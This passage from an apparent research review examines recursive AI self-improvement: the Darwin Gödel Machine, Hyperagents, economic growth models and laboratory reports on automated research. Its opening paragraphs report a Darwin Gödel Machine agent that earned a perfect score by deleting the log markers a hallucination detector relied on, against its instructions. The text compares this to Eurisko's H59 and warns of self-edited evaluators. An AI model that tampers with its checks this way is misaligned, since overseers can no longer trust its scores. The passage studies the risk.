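In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the different goal of producing agents that made up tool use less often. With long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes described running a tool and invented the results without running it. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it ran a tool, so the detector counted any marker in the model's own text as a made-up tool run.

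One agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers from the log, against its instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the detector could not catch the model if it kept inventing results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

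Eurisko's H59 had raised its own rating in much the same way. In both systems, the score depended partly on evidence from code that the program could edit. Denying the agent access to the scoring function was not enough, because the agent could still change what the function measured.

### Successors that loosen the fixed parts

The DGM chooses parents mainly by their own scores, although an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, from October 2025, addresses this with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Under such a measure, an agent that scores 30% but has children at 45% can outrank one that scores 40% but has children that never improve. EvoTreeNAD ranks its image networks on a similar principle. People designed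 the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule, and the system does not rewrite it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system change more of itself. The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. That makes sense for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become a better programmer. A hyperagent therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The first meta agent is told simply to modify any part of the code, instead of being given the DGM's long, fixed instructions for finding improvements.

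Hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot. They were also tested on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The scores below are medians of five runs on unseen tasks.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
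| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Human-designed baseline | 63% | 0.348 |

The starting agent got 0% on papers because it did not give its answers in the required format. Guessing would score about 50%, so the gain in judgement is much smaller than 71 points. The differences between hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM were not statistically significant, but hyperagents reached this level without anyone adapting the instructions.

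One experiment tested how well meta agents could improve other agents. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent that grades Olympiad mathematics solutions. The meta agents could not change themselves during this test. The median gain was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the evolved task agents gave 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the meta agents.

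This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than the DGM's coding scores, because it separates skill at improving agents from skill at the task. But the starting grader also scored 0 because of its output format, so learning to fix the format may account for much of the gain. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing themselves, those that began with evolved code reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Starting from a good human-designed grader gives a better idea of the gains beyond basic repairs like fixing the format. On the full grading benchmark, 200 iterations raised that grader's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%.

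The evolved meta agents kept records of past scores and notes on what had worked. In one case, the system detected that it was accepting 99% of papers, which gave an accuracy of 49%. It corrected this and raised its accuracy to 63%. Human researchers have long kept such records, so the agents rediscovered useful practices.

In a further experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it arrived at a version of the upper confidence bound, a rule that researchers published in 2002. The rule adds a bonus to each agent's score:

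$$\text{bonus} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of children, $n$ is the number this agent has, and $c$ sets how much the system explores. With $N = 50$ and $c = 1$, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.98, and one with 15 gets 0.50. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. These differences were not significant either, and there is no sign that the system found a better rule than people had.

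Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. *Hyperagents* suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and proposes letting the system develop new tasks and evaluators as it improves. That might keep progress going, but if a system can edit its own evaluator, weakening the test could be easier than getting better at the task. The agent that removed its markers illustrates this risk.

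## Whether recursive self-improvement needs new building blocks

Sceptics of recursive self-improvement expect any system that works only with human-made parts to level off, as the hyperagents did, because it will eventually run out of good ways to arrange those parts.

### Good's claim and the argument over Eurisko

The statistician I. J. Good argued the opposite in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, with extending this argument and popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky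 stressed that scientists have improved their tools and methods for centuries but their brains have hardly changed, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the designer too.

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly recursive self-improvement could happen. Eurisko was an awkward example for Yudkowsky because it rewrote its own heuristics and still stopped making progress. He concluded that a program can modify itself yet gain too little from each round to keep the process going. Hanson preferred Lenat's own conclusion that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat had acted on it by starting Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. The sceptics' objection is closer to Hanson's reading, in which Eurisko started with too small a library. As with AM, no controlled comparison shows which reading is right.

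François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, raised a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give later scientists better tools. Yet in his view it progresses at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel the gains. This objection applies even to a system that can invent its own parts, as scientists can. One reply is Yudkowsky's point about fixed brains. Another is that nobody has a good unit for measuring scientific progress, so calling it "steady" is partly a matter of judgement.

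### Clune's case for automating the search

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, accepts that general AI may need many more building blocks but argues that collecting them by hand is probably the slower way to build it. He lists 58 candidates, from convolution and attention to value functions and training curricula, and calls the list very partial. People would have to find the right version of each, invent the missing ones, and then combine dozens or hundreds of them. Combining them is hard because a block that works well with some blocks may work badly with others.

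His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much as possible by itself. It would search for architectures, learning algorithms, and training environments. Clune gives two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is the history of computer vision, where people initially wrote whole systems by hand, then designed the visual features and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the features too. He expects learning to replace hand design in the same way for architectures and learning algorithms. The second reason is that evolution, a simple process, has already produced human intelligence.

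Clune concedes that evolution needed an enormous amount of computation and that people may still have to supply the basic materials, such as the types of artificial neuron. Another weakness is in the comparison with vision, because a network that learns visual features gets an error signal from every image, while most searches for new designs get one score per training run. Clune supports his prediction with architecture searches that had beaten human-designed image networks, but the best-known searches of that period chose from lists of human-designed layers.

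He also thinks a search aimed directly at general intelligence would probably fail. Giving IQ tests to bacteria and breeding the best scorers would not produce intelligence, because no bacterium would score at all. He adds that the microwave oven came out of radar research, and that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to it. If he is right, automating the search for building blocks also requires closing the verifier gap.

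### More combinations than anyone can test

Recursive self-improvement doesn't need new building blocks to get started. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li and colleagues set four conditions for a system that recursively redesigns itself. People must be able to inspect and modify the target system, an AI-driven process must propose the changes, feedback must determine which changes are kept, and the next round must be able to start from those changes. None of these conditions requires anything historically new, and the Darwin Gödel Machine met them mostly with tools that programmers already had. It is harder to say how long such a process can keep making gains.

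One answer, from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), is that a stock of ideas can grow by combining the ideas already in it. A stock of $n$ ideas can form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. Some pairs prove useful and join the stock, where they can form new pairs.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, can test 50 pairs a year, and finds that one pair in 50 works. Testing the original 4,950 pairs would take 99 years. But each year the pair that works becomes a new idea, which forms at least 100 new pairs with the existing ones, so the backlog of untested pairs grows. With $n$ ideas, the backlog grows whenever the share of pairs that work is greater than $1/n$. Weitzman concluded that growth may eventually depend less on having ideas than on the capacity to turn them into something usable. For a meta-optimiser, that capacity is mostly the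 computing power for training runs.

A large backlog isn't necessarily valuable. If the laboratory tried its most promising pairs first, later pairs would work less often, or add less when they worked. Weitzman's argument therefore counters the claim that combinations run out, but doesn't establish whether the remaining ones are worth testing.

Patent records offer some evidence that invention can continue when few new building blocks appear. In 2015, Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. New codes had become much rarer, but inventors kept combining existing technologies in new ways at a steady rate relative to the number of patents. However, officials decide when a technology deserves its own code, so an original device can end up under old ones. Counting patents also gives trivial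 and important combinations equal weight.

The transformer, the most important architecture of the past decade, was a new component, but it too was made almost entirely from existing parts. When researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, recurrent networks had been using attention to translate sentences since 2014. Skip connections dated from 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a suitable range, dated from 2016. The researchers replaced recurrence with attention and ran several attention operations side by side.

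This is the right human standard for judging meta-optimisers. A search that had the transformer's parts in 2016 could in principle have found the transformer, so recombination isn't limited to small gains.

### How much of the progress came from one architecture

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much various changes had improved language models. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms let a 2023 training method match a 2012 one with 1/22,000 of the computation.

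Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, changed components such as its activation function and optimiser one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, and including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they come to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

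The rest of the progress seems to depend on scale. When the researchers trained increasingly large LSTMs and transformers, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352. The benefit of the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which is to use more training data relative to model size, also grows with scale.

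| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale. On these figures, a system that found only the improvements in the third row would have made about an eighth of the progress. Many results in earlier sections, such as better activation functions and optimisers, are improvements of this kind.

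These figures rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data might explain part of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They also didn't cover the reinforcement learning that has mattered so much since 2023. When they varied the difference in scaling between the two architectures by 25% either way, the first two rows still accounted for most of the progress.

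If the result is roughly right, it supports part of the sceptics' case, because progress depended heavily on a rare new building block and refining the LSTM would have been a poor substitute. But that new block recombined existing ones, so the sceptics still have to explain why a machine could not find the next one.

The evaluator may be such a reason. At the smallest scale, all the tested changes together, including the transformer, gave less than an eightfold gain. A search that tested only tiny models would have shown little sign of the 352-fold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms could do worse on small models and better on large ones, like the discarded training rule in the digit example.

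### What happens when ideas get harder to find

An economic model shows what an exhausted library would do to recursive self-improvement. Let $A$ be the level of software, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability. For example, the computation needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $A$ rose 700-fold by that measure. Following a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of improvement $\dot A$ depends on research effort $L$ and on the level already reached:

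$$\dot A \propto L^{a} A^{1-b}$$

The exponent $a$ is the return to research effort. If $a = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the improvement. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort and $b = 0.7$, doubling $A$ cuts its growth rate to $2^{-0.7}$, or about 62%, of what it was.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effective effort rises in proportion to $A$. Replacing $L$ with $A$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

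$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{a-b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.7$, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23. With $b = 1.3$, each doubling multiplies it by 0.81. The system improves itself in both cases, but its growth rate rises only in the first.

If the first doubling takes a year with $b = 0.7$, each later one takes 19% less time than the one before, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 5.3 years. That is physically impossible, so the exponents would eventually have to change. With $b = 1.3$, progress slows but never stops, and the tenth doubling takes about 6.5 times as long as the first.

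An exhausted library would raise $b$, because each further gain would need more trials. In the laboratory example, if the share of pairs that work fell from one in 50 to one in 500, each new idea would take ten times as many tests. A new building block would lower $b$, at least for a time, by opening up combinations nobody had tried. The sceptics are therefore in effect predicting that $b$ will rise above $a$ and stay there unless people keep adding parts.

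Cunningham and colleagues show how a system could accelerate briefly and then stall. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages, each taking 50 hours, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement reduces the total from 100 hours to 55. A further tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5, and the total can't fall below 50 unless the first stage also improves. Some parts also have limits of their own, so a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The researchers expect AI to help more where results are easy to check, as in speeding up models that are already trained, than in designing architectures. If so, the early gains would come from the work that reaches its limits soonest.

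Gundlach and colleagues' result adds another possible limit. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability $C$ depends on training compute $T$ like this:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T = 10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms would then not help without more chips, however inventive the system was. But the dependence on scale may not be fundamental. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets kept growing.

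### Estimates of the two exponents

Past growth gives a rough estimate of $a/b$. If software improves at a constant rate $g_A$ while research effort grows at rate $g_R$, the benefit of more effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. That requires $a\,g_R = b\,g_A$, so

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

In their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both software efficiency and research effort have tripled each year. This gives $a/b = 1$, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

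AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the calculation must also include how much research productivity rises as models improve. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ECI has risen by around 6.5 points when $A$ has grown by a factor of about 2.7. With $a/b = 1$, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

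They estimate that the current figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer model had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16}$, or about 1.09, per point.

The threshold is very sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. The table shows the result of their formula for each one, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

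| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | $a/b$ | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, figure used in the main calculation | 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of development (2025) | 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of development (2026) | 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

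With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. But if software has been improving that fast, research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The published evidence therefore isn't enough to determine whether $b$ is above or below $a$.

The 9% figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the figure to about 4%, below every threshold in the table. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent growth could have been faster. If productivity had gone from double to quadruple over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold in the main calculation.

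Other weaknesses come from missing data. AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, so nobody can weight these properly in $g_R$. One study tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but its results were inconclusive. This uncertainty matters particularly for new building blocks, because testing them requires training models.

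*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Suppose each improvement leads to another 0.9 times as large in the next development cycle. The improvements then add up to ten times the first one, a large but finite gain. If the number is 1.1, the gains keep growing. According to the paper, progress can be fast below the threshold, and a system can pass it before anyone sees an acceleration.

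### What the laboratories report

Anthropic published its first regular measurements of automated research in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

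Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not whether the work produces anything new. For example, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while only tuning familiar designs.

Automating more work doesn't always speed up progress proportionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even instant coding would at most double the project's speed.

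Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is evidence against a very rapid acceleration, but not against a slower one. With $a - b = 0.3$, software would have to become about ten times as efficient before its growth rate doubled. At a threefold improvement a year, that would take roughly two years after the loop became self-sustaining, or somewhat less because the pace would be increasing.

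Reports by staff are weaker evidence. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. It also criticises the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

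OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although available computing power had also grown a lot. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. They had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

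OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring training runs have grown noticeably since then, and high-level planning is still a very small share. This suggests that agents mostly carry out ideas that people have chosen, but share of output is a poor measure of importance. The central idea of the transformer, for example, fits in a sentence, while the code and experiments needed to test it take up far more text.

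Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Choosing experiments well would help a search use its computing power well. Recognising a new building block whose benefit appears only on much larger models is harder, and the comparison didn't test that.
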